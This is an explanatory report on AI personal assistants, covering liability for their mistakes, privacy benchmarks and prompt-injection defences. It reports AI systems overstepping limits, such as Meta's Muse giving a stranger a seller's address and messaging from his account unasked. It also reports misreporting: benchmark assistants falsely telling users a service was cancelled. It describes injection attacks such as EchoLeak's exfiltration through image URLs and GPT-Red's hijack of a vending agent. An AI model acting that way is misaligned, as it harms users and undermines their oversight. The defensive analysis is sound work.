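The EU has no special liability rule for bad purchases made by an AI assistant. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. A new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, not for purely financial loss.

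### Questions the courts have not settled

The rules on unauthorised payments refer to a "person" who uses the account, and an assistant is not a person. A bank could argue that the assistant is the customer's tool, so the customer made the payment, or that it is like a relative who was given the card. Under either argument, the customer bears the loss if the assistant merely misunderstood. The Ninth Circuit's view of Perplexity's assistant as a tool helped users gain access to Amazon, but applying the same view to payments could make users pay for an assistant's mistakes.

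US law usually protects a customer if a thief uses a stolen card number, but offers much less protection if a fraudster persuades the customer to send the money. It is harder to classify a case where a hidden instruction makes an assistant pay a criminal, because the customer gave the assistant access but was not persuaded to send the money. In Britain, banks must reimburse many victims of bank-transfer scams up to £85,000. It is unclear whether that covers a customer if the fraudster manipulated only their assistant.

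Courts sometimes cancel a contract if one side knew that the other had made a serious mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market price. It asked what the programmer knew when writing the software, and upheld the trades. That test is hard to apply when a model makes a purchase, because nobody wrote a rule for that particular purchase.

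### Store credit instead of a refund

Suppose the television's price fell by $300 and the user approved "a refund request" for the difference. The store's website offered $300 in store credit, and the dot clicked "accept". A regular customer might lose very little, but someone who never shops there again would lose the full $300.

The rules on unauthorised payments do not help, because no money left the user's account. A card dispute would probably fail too, since the store delivered the right television at the agreed price. If the store had promised $300 back to the card and never sent it, the user would have a much better case.

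The dispute therefore depends mainly on whether the user is bound by the dot's acceptance. The store can argue that the acceptance came from the customer's own account and that programs can form contracts. The user can reply that they authorised the dot to make a request but not to agree to a settlement. But the store never saw that limit, and it may have had no reason to suspect it was dealing with software. The user's position is stronger if the store's policy promises money back or if the page hid the cash option, and weaker if the user has already spent some of the credit.

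The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's program, if that program gave them no chance to correct the error. It is not clear that the rule applies when the user's own program makes the mistake.

The user could also complain to OpenAI. According to its guidance on the cloud browser, ChatGPT is designed to ask before an action that is hard to undo or creates a financial or legal commitment. Accepting the credit seems to be such an action, so the dot should have asked a second time. But that wording does not guarantee it will, and a lawsuit over $300 would rarely be worth the trouble. If the store refuses to reverse the credit, the user will probably bear the loss.

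A payment protocol would not have caught this mistake, because the dot was not buying anything. A more precise approval might have caught it: "Ask for $300 back on the original card, and check with me before accepting anything else." The assistant's maker could put that instruction in the prompt today, but the model would still have to recognise that store credit is not a refund to the card.

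## Finding the right personal facts and sharing them only where they belong

If a user tells the assistant to check with them before accepting store credit, it must still have that instruction when the store replies, perhaps a week later. It also has to find one receipt among thousands of messages, then send the store the order number and nothing else it read along the way.

### How an assistant gets to know its user

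The software can give the model personal facts by loading whole records into its context, searching for a few relevant ones, or adding notes saved from earlier conversations.

The simplest method is to load all of a person's data into the model. A test called MyPCBench has 2,398 emails, which at about 300 tokens each come to some 720,000 tokens and would fit into a model that accepts a million. But somebody who receives 50 emails a day collects that many in seven weeks, and a full year would take about 5.5 million tokens. Loading everything is also expensive. If an errand takes 20 steps and the software sends all 2,398 emails at every step, the model handles 14.4 million tokens to find one receipt. Makers can lower the cost by storing the processed text and reusing it, but the model still has to pick out the right message.

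Search gives the assistant much less to read, since ten emails come to only 3,000 tokens. A keyword search finds messages containing particular words. A search by meaning converts each message into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists, and returns the messages whose lists are closest to the query's. Both work well for finding a receipt, because the assistant knows what it is looking for, but they are little help with a fact that nobody thinks to look up. For example, if the user asks for a table for their sister's birthday, a search for restaurants will probably miss an email she sent two years ago about a cake, in which she mentioned a nut allergy.

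Memory notes are short texts that the assistant saves for later, such as "prefers aisle seats". Some agents also read a file of standing instructions when they start work. MK's *Your AI agent will run your errands* describes such files, with names like "soul.md", as listing an agent's values and what it must not do without asking. Notes take up little space, but somebody has to decide what to save before anyone knows what will matter, so an assistant that noted the cake order might well have left out the allergy.

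### Old, lost and missing facts

Old records stay in the mailbox after the facts change. A user who once wanted the cheapest flight may now insist on a nonstop one, and a search can return either preference. Following the newest note is sensible, and ordinary software can do it if the notes have dates, but this fails when the newest note was an exception. Someone who asked for an aisle seat in March because of a sore knee may want the window again in June, so the assistant has to work out which seat they usually prefer.

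Instructions can also disappear during a long task. When the context fills up, the software may replace earlier messages with a summary. If the summary leaves out "don't go below $80", the model keeps negotiating without a minimum price.

Some constraints are not recorded anywhere. Sacra's *Calendar as a Personal Chief of Staff* describes a head of product at a software startup who manages several calendars by typing requests to OpenAI's Codex. Codex moved an event to a Monday slot that looked free because the user had not put a drive to Salt Lake on the calendar. After a correction, Codex moved the event again, but it did not reliably remember the drive when scheduling later events.

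The connection to the calendar worked each time. A human secretary might have made the same mistake once, but would have remembered the correction. Storing corrections better is an engineering job. Recognizing that a Monday with nothing on the calendar might not be free is harder, and an assistant that asked about every empty slot would be no help.

### Anticipating what the user has not said

*π-Bench* (May 2026) tests how well assistants handle such unstated needs. Its 100 tasks, written with the help of experts, involve five fictional users: a researcher, a marketer, a pharmacist, a law trainee and a financier. Each user has 20 sessions with the assistant, and those sessions share a set of files. In some groups of tasks, a later request depends on something from an earlier session, such as the user's preferred file format.

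A session starts with a short request that leaves out several of the user's needs, which the researchers call hidden intents. A simulated user then replies to the assistant and records how it handled each one:

- **Completed:** the assistant met the need without the user stating it.
- **Inferred:** the assistant asked a question aimed at the need, and the user answered.
- **Provided:** the assistant did neither, so the user had to bring it up.

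The proactivity score is the share of hidden intents in the "completed" and "inferred" groups. An assistant that meets four of a task's ten hidden intents unprompted and asks about two more scores 60%. A separate completeness score is the share of checklist items that the finished work satisfies, such as creating the right file with the right fields.

The table shows four of the nine models tested.

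| Model | Proactivity, all users | Completeness, all users | Proactivity, researcher | Proactivity, pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 65.6% | 46.0% | 75.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.5% | 67.6% | 50.3% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.1% | 60.0% | 41.1% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.3% | 57.8% | 29.0% | 75.9% |

Even GPT-5.4 missed a third of the hidden needs, which the user then had to bring up. The models missed far more of the researcher's needs than the pharmacist's. DeepSeek anticipated only 29% of the researcher's needs but satisfied 66.9% of the checklist items, because the simulated user supplied whatever it had missed. A real user might not notice the gap until after sending the work, so the completeness scores are probably too high. Opus, by contrast, anticipated 82.8% of the pharmacist's needs but satisfied 68.6% of the checklist.

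The researchers also found that earlier sessions helped assistants anticipate a user's needs in later ones. Newer models have since replaced the four they tested.

The proactivity score penalizes missed needs but not overstepping. An assistant that asks ten pointless questions along with the right one gets full credit. So could one that finishes a report and sends it to a client without being asked, unless the checklist rules that out. Whether such an action is welcome often depends on what is shared and with whom.

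### One appointment, two recipients

Suppose the user has a cardiologist appointment on Thursday at three. Their spouse needs to know, because someone has to pick up the children from school. A client who asks to meet at that time needs to know only that the user is busy.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains the difference. In this theory, privacy means that information flows in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it, so a fact is not simply private or public. Each flow has five parts, which the table lists for the appointment.

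| | Message to the spouse | Message to the client |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The assistant, for the user | The assistant, for the user |
| Recipient | Spouse | Client |
| Person the information is about | The user | The user |
| Type of information | Health and whereabouts | Availability |
| Condition for sharing (the "transmission principle") | Couples confide in each other and plan together | Business contacts learn what the work requires |
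| Suitable text | "I'm at the cardiologist at three. Can you get the kids?" | "I'm not free at three. Would 4:30 work?" |

Permissions to read a calendar and send mail allow both messages, and would also let the assistant tell the client about the cardiologist. A "medical, keep private" label would prevent that, but it would also block the message to the spouse.

The right answer also varies from person to person. Some people, for example, would not tell their spouse about a heart test until they had the result. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested whether models can predict such choices. Nine models received facts about 1,000 people from five published studies, including their experience with AI and their stated views on privacy, and predicted how each person had answered questions about sharing data. The best model was right 40.4% of the time. Random guessing would score 20%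 on the five-point scale most of the studies used.

Larger models and longer reasoning made almost no difference. People's stated views on privacy were often not the best guide either, because those who said they worried about sharing data often shared it anyway. A setup questionnaire asking users how much they value privacy would therefore be less useful than an assistant's maker might hope.

### How often assistants overshare

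Models have learned the general norms better than their behaviour suggests. In *PrivacyFlow*, published in October, Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) first tested an agent built with the open-source program OpenClaw on 39 sequences of office and household tasks. They found 87 privacy failures in 240 steps, and the agent had completed the task in 67 of the 87. For example, it scheduled a meeting to dismiss an employee and revealed a covert investigation to that employee. It also told a food bank coordinator about a volunteer's recovery from addiction.

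A user who checked only whether the meeting was on the calendar would have seen nothing wrong.

The researchers then built a larger test, PrivacyBench, with 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences. Each sequence follows one user through four to eight tasks involving mail, a calendar and notes, with new messages arriving between tasks. Every sensitive fact has a hidden list of the people who may know it. No message carries a label such as "confidential", so the assistant has to judge from the situation what it can share and with whom. Every task can be completed without leaking anything. Separate models check whether the assistant finished the task and whether any sensitive fact reached someone not on its list.

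Six models did the tasks well, with average scores between 0.846 and 0.970 out of 1. They avoided a leak in 68.1% to 89.5% of steps, but only 13.0% to 52.9% of sequences were free of leaks. Independent mistakes would produce about the same drop, since a model that avoids leaks in 89.5% of steps would get through six in a row without one about 51% of the time. An assistant that handles dozens of messages a day would rarely go a week without a leak.

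Adding privacy instructions to the prompt changed the pass rate for steps by at most 3.2 percentage points, and sometimes lowered it. PrivacyFlow, the team's own defence, makes the model plan each disclosure before acting:

1. The model rates how sensitive each piece of requested data is.
2. It traces where the data came from, whom it concerns and why the task needs it.
3. It considers what the recipient already knows and what they could work out from the message.
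4. It weighs the likely harm against the usefulness of sharing.
5. It then sends a trimmed version, blocks the message or asks the user.

The third step deals with leaks that a filter for forbidden words would miss. If the assistant tells the client that the user will be "at the Heart Centre until four", the client can guess at a diagnosis even though the message doesn't mention one. The plan also has to account for everyone who will see the information, because the whole office can see an entry called "cardiologist" on a shared work calendar.

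PrivacyFlow raised the share of leak-free sequences by 22 to 55 percentage points, using the same models. This is good evidence that much of the problem lies in how engineers organise the work around a model. It is far from a complete fix, though, because the model that started at 13.0% reached at most 68.2%, so it still leaked in at least 31.8% of sequences. Models also wrote the scenarios and judged the results, and people might disagree with them in some cases about what counts as a leak. Letting PrivacyFlow consult the user helped it complete more tasks within the rules, but left the user with some of the work.

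### Assistants that ask less and leak less

*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested whether an assistant that protects privacy by asking questions has to annoy its user. The test first appeared in July. Liu has since rebuilt it from scratch, and the new results replace the original ones.

In each run, a model books or buys something for a scripted user on a scripted website. It has the user's request, dated notes of past preferences and 12 personal details, including a passport number and a health condition. The user has told it to share only what the service needs, and to ask before sharing two particular details. Liu wrote 192 situations, from flights to phone plans, and made ten versions of each, one plain and nine that each change one thing, such as adding an out-of-date note or a sponsored result.

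A run succeeds only if the assistant buys the right thing, stays within its budget and authority, shares no unnecessary detail, gets consent where the user required it, and reports truthfully. Liu counted unnecessary questions separately. The table gives results for five of the 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Model | Success | Unnecessary questions per run | Share of required questions asked |
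|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 82% | 0.03 | 82% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 43% | 0.04 | 57% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 33% | 2.44 | 66% |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 30% | 0.29 | 42% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10% | 0.47 | 22% |

Across all 17 models, those that followed the user's wishes most faithfully also tended to ask the fewest unnecessary questions. The rank correlation between success and unnecessary questions was −0.67, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. GLM asked more than two unnecessary questions per run and still failed to ask a third of the necessary ones.

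Asking fewer questions does not necessarily make an assistant faithful. The two larger Gemma models in the table asked about equally few questions, but one succeeded nearly twice as often. More capable models probably ask less and succeed more often because they can tell when a question matters.

Ordinary web forms caused the most problems. When the checkout page added two "recommended" fields that the service did not need, the assistant sent an unneeded detail in 58% of runs, up from 2.4%. The most common breach, which occurred in 22% of runs, was sending a detail that the user had told the assistant to ask about first.

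Liu tried two remedies on two of the models: a checklist in the prompt and a filter that removed optional fields, reviews and sales labels from the page. They raised success by at most nine points. Moving from the 12B to the 31B Gemma raised it by 39, so this test supports the view that models are still the limit. However, Liu ran the models with reasoning switched off or set low, and did not test the leading companies' closed models. A simple rule-based program written for the test scored 100% without asking any unnecessary questions.

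In another 288 scenarios, the assistant tried to cancel a service while the company tried to keep the customer. No model gave in when the user had ruled out retention offers in advance. Without that one-sentence instruction, four models accepted an offer or a pause. In 184 of the 440 attempts that failed because of the company's obstruction, the assistant told the user that it had cancelled the service.

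### The Muse address incident

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, a buyer he did not know was outside his home late at night. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse had agreed to a deal, given out his address and arranged the pickup, according to an Associated Press story by Grantham-Philips (2026), *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*. When the buyer arrived, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, also without his knowledge.

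David Singleton of Meta's AI division gave the company's first response, saying he had contacted Robb to investigate. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reported that Singleton also defended the product, saying Meta had looked into similar reports before and consistently found that Muse had followed instructions and asked for permission properly.

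The later explanation partly supports Robb. He learned that he had chosen "always allow" when he connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, where he had stored a pickup address. He had assumed that Muse would still ask him before accepting an offer or telling anyone where he lived.

Marketplace sellers normally give buyers an address, so the recipient and the type of information were both ordinary. Sharing it was inappropriate here because sellers give out an address on the understanding that they have agreed to the visit and will be there. "Always allow" did not cover that condition, and few people would read it as consent to a stranger coming round at night. Meta could require separate approval for accepting an offer or sending an address. A model with better judgement might have asked even without that requirement.

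Muse made a different kind of mistake with another of Robb's items, seeming to suggest that he would accept $100 less than his minimum. Meta acknowledged the error but didn't explain it. Robb had stated this limit, so ordinary software could enforce it by blocking any message that offers a lower price. He later disconnected Muse from most of his apps, though he said he would consider using it again.

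### Software that checks each disclosure

Fixed software can check personal details as well as prices. In April 2026, Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, described a system called GAAP that sits between an assistant and outside services. It does not rely on the model to behave well. Suppose the user wants to check in for a flight:

1. The user types "check me in for my flight" and leaves out personal details. GAAP treats anything in the prompt as already shared with the model.
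2. The model writes a plan in a simple programming language. The plan refers to details by name, such as "passport number", without containing the number itself.
3. GAAP fetches the value from a private store or a connected account and attaches a label, which stays with the value wherever the plan uses it.
4. Before each call to an outside service, GAAP works out who would receive the data. It uses notes that describe each tool. An email, for instance, reaches both the mail provider and the recipient.
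5. GAAP looks up whether the user has allowed that recipient to have that detail. If there is no answer on file, it pauses, asks the user and saves the reply.
6. GAAP records what it sent. If the user later wants to email the airline's confirmation to a friend, GAAP recognises that the confirmation may contain the passport number, and checks whether the friend may have it.

In the researchers' tests, GAAP blocked every attempt to extract private data, including attacks that got past other defences. It probably would also have stopped Muse from sharing Robb's address, provided it treated each buyer as a new recipient, because Robb would have seen a question about sending the address to that person.

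GAAP's protection lowered the rate of completed tasks by up to 10%. It also requires people to write and check notes for every tool, which the researchers hope volunteers will do. Because the system depends on tools with a fixed format, it does not suit an assistant that clicks through websites.

GAAP's caution can also produce needless questions. After check-in, it treats any text from the airline as if it might contain the user's passport number, even if the text only gives a gate. A user with 10 private details and 20 regular contacts could face up to 200 separate questions, though each only once. Because GAAP saves the answers, a buyer who received the user's address for one sale would still have permission to receive it after the sale was over.

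GAAP also controls only where data goes, so it would not stop the assistant from checking in for the wrong flight. It leaves the user, who may already be tired of prompts, to decide what is appropriate.

### What makers keep and train on

Controls on outgoing messages do not limit what the assistant's maker holds. OpenAI stores users' content on its own and its contractors' systems in the US and other countries, and a limited number of its staff can see it. OpenAI also sends selected portions to contractors for data labelling and safety work. It promises on its privacy page never to sell users' data or share their conversations with advertisers. Users can export or delete their chats.

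They can also control whether OpenAI trains on those chats. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that allowing this helps improve its models for everyone. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal identifiers from training data where possible. Users can stop dots from sharing memory with ChatGPT, but Grantham-Philips notes that this does not automatically delete what a dot has already received.

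Fried (2026) reported in *Meta's new motto* that Meta has made privacy a selling point for Muse. Users can delete their message history and some other information. But Walsh (2026) reports in *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network*, a strongly critical newsletter post, that Meta trains on people's conversations with Muse and on the agent's activity by default. If so, the errands a person gives Muse become training data unless they change the settings.

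TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) describes internal instructions for Muse to map its users and their contacts, and to share anonymised insights across its system. Meta says each user's information stays secure. According to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026), Montana's attorney general was leading an investigation by several states in November into reports that Muse had profiled users and shown some of them other people's bank balances. If those reports are right, Meta's own service exposed the balances, and users could not have prevented it by choosing recipients carefully.

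As TIME describes it, Muse maps some people who do not use it. An assistant that reads a user's inbox also reads messages from friends, relatives and clients, who shared them with the user, not with the user's software company. The user can change the settings or delete the account, but a friend who once emailed about a divorce may not know that the assistant exists.

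## Hostile instructions hidden in emails and web pages

Strangers can send instructions to an inbox that an assistant reads, and the model may carry them out as if they came from the user. Programmers call this prompt injection. An attacker could use it to steal private messages, send scams from the user's account or spend the user's money. The instructions can be in anything the assistant reads, including web pages, shared documents and product reviews. The attacker can hide them from human readers, for example by using white letters on a white page.

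### Why a model follows a stranger's text

A model receives one long sequence of tokens, which the assistant's software assembles from the maker's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier tool calls. Markers show where each part begins and its source, but the markers are tokens too, and the model learned what they mean only through training. Nothing in the model's structure stops the text of an email from affecting its next action as strongly as the user's words do.

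Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, as he explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). In SQL injection, somebody types database commands into a form on a website, and the site's database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. They cannot do the same for a model, because the user's orders and a stranger's email are both ordinary language in the same sequence.

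The model also can't ignore every request that comes from outside. When the store replies to the refund claim and asks for a photo of the receipt, the user wants the assistant to send one. A thief might ask for the same photo in the same words. The assistant has to judge whether the sender has a legitimate reason to ask, and the thief will write the email to make it seem that they do.

Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users try to make a model produce something its maker forbids. In prompt injection, the user is the victim, as when an email hijacks their assistant. AI companies blur this distinction slightly by calling a user's attempt to override the maker's instructions "direct" prompt injection, and text planted in outside material "indirect" prompt injection. A personal assistant's user has little reason to attack it, so the indirect kind is the one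 to worry about.

### Three conditions for data theft

According to Willison, an attacker can easily steal data from an assistant that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world.

An ordinary personal assistant meets all three conditions. The mailbox meets two of them, because it holds years of private messages and anyone who knows the email address can add to it. The assistant meets the third because it can send data out by email or through a web form. It can also leak data just by opening a web page, because the URL it requests can contain the stolen text, so letting the assistant read mail but not send it doesn't prevent every leak.

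Willison lists 14 cases of this kind between April 2023 and February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app. The makers fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. That works when one company controls the whole product. But the Model Context Protocol encourages people to combine tools from different sources, and no company checks the combination. Even a single connector can make an attack possible. One for the code-hosting site GitHub could read public comments that anyone might have written, open private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

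### EchoLeak and the cases of 2026

The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's emails and files. Aim Security discovered it in 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it and said no customers had been affected. The attacker only had to send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could gather confidential data from the employee's files and place it in the web address of an image. The employee's browser would then request the image automatically, sending the data to the attacker.

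The researchers' email got past Microsoft's existing filter for injected instructions. The theft needed no click or approval (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*), so an approval prompt before sending mail would not have helped.

In May 2026 Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building agents. Cross reports that injected text could make an agent run unauthorised code because of how the toolkit turned the model's output into tool calls. The flaws were in the software around the model, so a more robust model would not have fixed them.

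OpenAI researchers hijacked an agent in daily use. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find and exploit such weaknesses, which the company tried on an AI-run vending machine in its office. GPT-Red refined its attack in a close simulation, where it had access to the agent's tool calls, before using it on the real machine. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

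Willison's conditions concern data theft, so they don't cover those three results, none of which required private data to leave the machine. They also wouldn't cover an assistant that deletes a user's calendar on a stranger's orders.

### Meta's rule of two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) built on Willison's conditions and added this kind of damage. Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of the following properties in one session:

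- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta intended the rule to apply until researchers could reliably detect and refuse injections.

In Meta's example, an email assistant receives spam containing instructions to forward the whole inbox to the attacker. Removing any one property stops the theft, but it would also take away something the assistant needs for the television refund.

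| Property removed | Why the theft fails | Effect on the refund |
|---|---|---|
| A: the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders | The spam never reaches the model | It misses the store's reply unless the user has listed the store |
| B: it has no access to real private data | There is nothing to steal | It cannot find the receipt |
| C: it writes only to trusted recipients, or after approval | The stolen mail cannot leave | It waits until the user is available |

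An agent can also change properties partway through a task. It might search the internet without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. This works better for research than for a refund, where the assistant has to read the store's messages, look up the order and reply, perhaps several times.

A message from a trusted sender can still carry an attack, because the sender's assistant may have been hijacked. Cross cites an October 2026 report on simulated tests in which injected text made agents copy that text into their own email replies, files and Slack posts. The next assistant would then receive the attack from a familiar address. Asking users for approval is also imperfect, because they tire of prompts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users of its coding tool approved about 93% of approval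 prompts.

Meta also acknowledged that the rule fits poorly with background work, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. Less than a year later, it launched Muse, which reads the user's inbox, holds their credentials and works in the background. If the user isn't there to approve each step, Muse's safety under the rule depends on the other checks being reliable.

### Training against an automated attacker

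OpenAI trained models to resist injected instructions by pitting them against an attacking model, GPT-Red, which it trained at the same time. In each exercise, GPT-Red controlled one part of what the defending model read, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page. GPT-Red earned a reward if the defender followed the planted instructions. The defender earned a reward for resisting them and finishing its original task, so it could not do well by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

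GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human testers. It could successfully attack nearly every model up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used these attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. The company found no loss of ordinary ability and no increase in needless refusals.

This is strong evidence that training helps, and that the earlier models' weakness did not come entirely from their design. But GPT-5.6 Sol had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the 0.05% measures its resistance to a familiar attacker. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. OpenAI says only that the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is "below 10%". The next class of attack may also work well until somebody finds it and trains against it.

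### Filters and isolated workspaces

A filter is a separate model or program that looks for injected instructions in incoming text, or for signs of them in the assistant's next actions. It can catch attacks that the main model misses, and its maker can update it without retraining that model. Willison distrusts products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep rewording a message until it gets through. Michael and Roesner also warn that filters are vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them.

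An isolated workspace limits the damage if an attack succeeds. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta designed its assistant assuming the agent "may be under attack". On each user's virtual machine, the agent, its tools and the user's working files are in a closed cell, while more sensitive data and the security software are outside it. Even full administrator rights inside the cell give no such rights over the rest of the machine.

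The agent never sees real passwords or tokens. All its requests to the outside world go through a checkpoint called Sentinel, which it cannot override. Other models and filters inspect the main model's inputs and outputs. Meta also pays outsiders who find security holes, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. The bounty implies that Meta considers such attacks possible, and Sheasha says Muse will still make mistakes.

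A workspace protects whatever the assistant has no permission to touch, but it does much less to protect the mailbox, which the user has deliberately connected. A hijacked assistant can misuse the mail token without seeing it by asking for a message to be sent in the normal way. The checkpoint then has to determine whether the user wanted that message, which again requires telling a good email from a bad one.

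OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives an example in which fixed rules can stop such an attack. A developer asks a coding agent to repair a bug, and text in the code tells the agent to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. The guide calls instructions to the model "a weak defense" and relies instead on the code repository, which blocks both changes and lets the agent propose a fix but not deploy it. The attack may waste some of the agent's time but goes no further. Companies can write such rules because they already know which changes to their code need review, but few people have a comparable list for their private mail.

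### CaMeL: planning before reading

A more thorough defence keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published the best-known design of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send a store the order number from a television receipt. CaMeL would handle it roughly like this:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: search the mailbox for the receipt, extract the order number, and email it to the store's claims address, which the user has supplied.
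2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line, starting with the search.
3. A second model reads the receipt and returns the order number. This model has no tools, so it cannot send anything even if the receipt contains hostile instructions.
4. The software labels each piece of data with its source and with who may receive it. Anything computed from that data keeps the labels.
5. Before each action, the software compares the labels with a set of security rules. One rule might forbid sending mail to an address that came from an untrusted message. If an action breaks a rule, the software blocks it or asks the user.

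The planning model never reads the email, so the email cannot add a step to the plan. This protection does not depend on any model recognising an attack.

CaMeL limits what the assistant does with data, but the attacker can still influence the data that the plan uses. A forged receipt could supply a false order number, which the assistant would send to the right store. If the user wanted a summary of the email, the attacker could make that misleading too.

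Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in email, banking, travel and workplace chat, with hundreds of attacks on them. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, while the same kind of assistant without the defence completed 84%. These 2025 results used that year's models, but seven percentage points was a small loss in exchange for a guarantee that training could not offer.

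The loss of usefulness is greater for tasks that nobody can plan in advance. If the user types "do whatever the school's email asks", the planning model would have to read the email to know the steps. It could write a plan with branches for likely answers, such as paying a fee or signing a form, but the school may ask for something else. Michael and Roesner also say that designs that divide work between models in this way struggle to stay flexible while running. People often want an assistant to react to other people's messages, so this loss matters more than AgentDojo's average suggests.

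Somebody also has to write the rules used in the fifth step. CaMeL and FIDES, a related system that tracks how data flows, build their rules into the design, so every user gets the same ones. PRUDENTIA extends FIDES by letting users override the defaults for each request. GAAP goes further by asking the user about each new recipient of a personal detail and saving the answers. These later designs fit individual users better, but they bring back some of the prompts that people tend to approve without reading.

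Many researchers now assume that the agent may act against its user. Of the 21 permission systems in Michael and Roesner's survey, ten treat the agent as the possible adversary, because injected text or its own errors could mislead it. Six have no stated threat model, which makes their protection hard to judge.

### What the robustness figures mean

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety document known as a system card and published on 7 October, covers prompt injection. Drawing on the card, the Chinese financial journalist 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct attacks, while Luna, the model for free users, resisted 95.80% and 99.79%. Cross gives the same figures for indirect injections and attributes them to a blog's analysis of the card.

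OpenAI had published figures for the previous generation in August, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The table expresses both sets of figures in terms of successful attacks.

| Model | Published | Successful indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | August 2026 | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | August 2026 | 2.94% |
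| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | October 2026 | 4.20% |

If OpenAI used the same attacks both times, Sol improved by about a quarter and Luna got worse. It may have made the test harder in between, in which case both models improved more than the table shows. OpenAI has since released newer models.

An attacker whose emails each have a 2.87% chance of success can improve the odds by sending more of them. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is about 25% (1 − 0.9713^10). With 24 attempts, it would be about 50%.

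Real attempts are not independent, however. Suppose the 2.87% came from a few situations in which the attack always works, and it never works elsewhere. Ten identical attempts in one situation would then succeed no more often than a single attempt. Anthropic's system card of February 2026 shows part of this effect. VentureBeat reports that, in one setting without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% after eight. So 25% is probably too high for an attacker who repeats much the same message, though one who learns from each failure could do better.

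Anthropic's safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%. That was an older model, but the result shows why a maker should publish the rate after many attempts as well as the average rate for a single attempt.

These rates are also a poor guide to the risk from ordinary mail, nearly all of which contains no attack. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages do not give the probability of a real breach. In an invented example, a user receives 50 emails a day, and one in 10,000 contains an injection as effective as those in the test. The user would receive about 1.8 attacks a year and have roughly a 5% chance that at least one succeeded. If ten million such people used the assistant, attackers would succeed more than 500,000 times a year. If one email in a million contained an attack, they would succeed about 5,000 times.

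The true share could rise as assistants spread, because wider use makes them more profitable to attack. Attackers can also buy the same assistant and practise on it, as GPT-Red did with a copy of the vending machine. But most attackers are less skilled than GPT-Red, and even if they fool the model, they can steal something only if the assistant has access to something worth taking and its other defences let the action through.

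### Whether layers of defence are enough

Willison argues that users should avoid combining the three conditions, because nobody knows how to prevent these attacks with complete reliability. Meta called prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" in 2025, and Cross cites a May 2026 paper arguing that it may be impossible to solve because of how models process language. On this view, a model that resists 97% of attacks is still unsafe, since attackers will look for the 3% that work.

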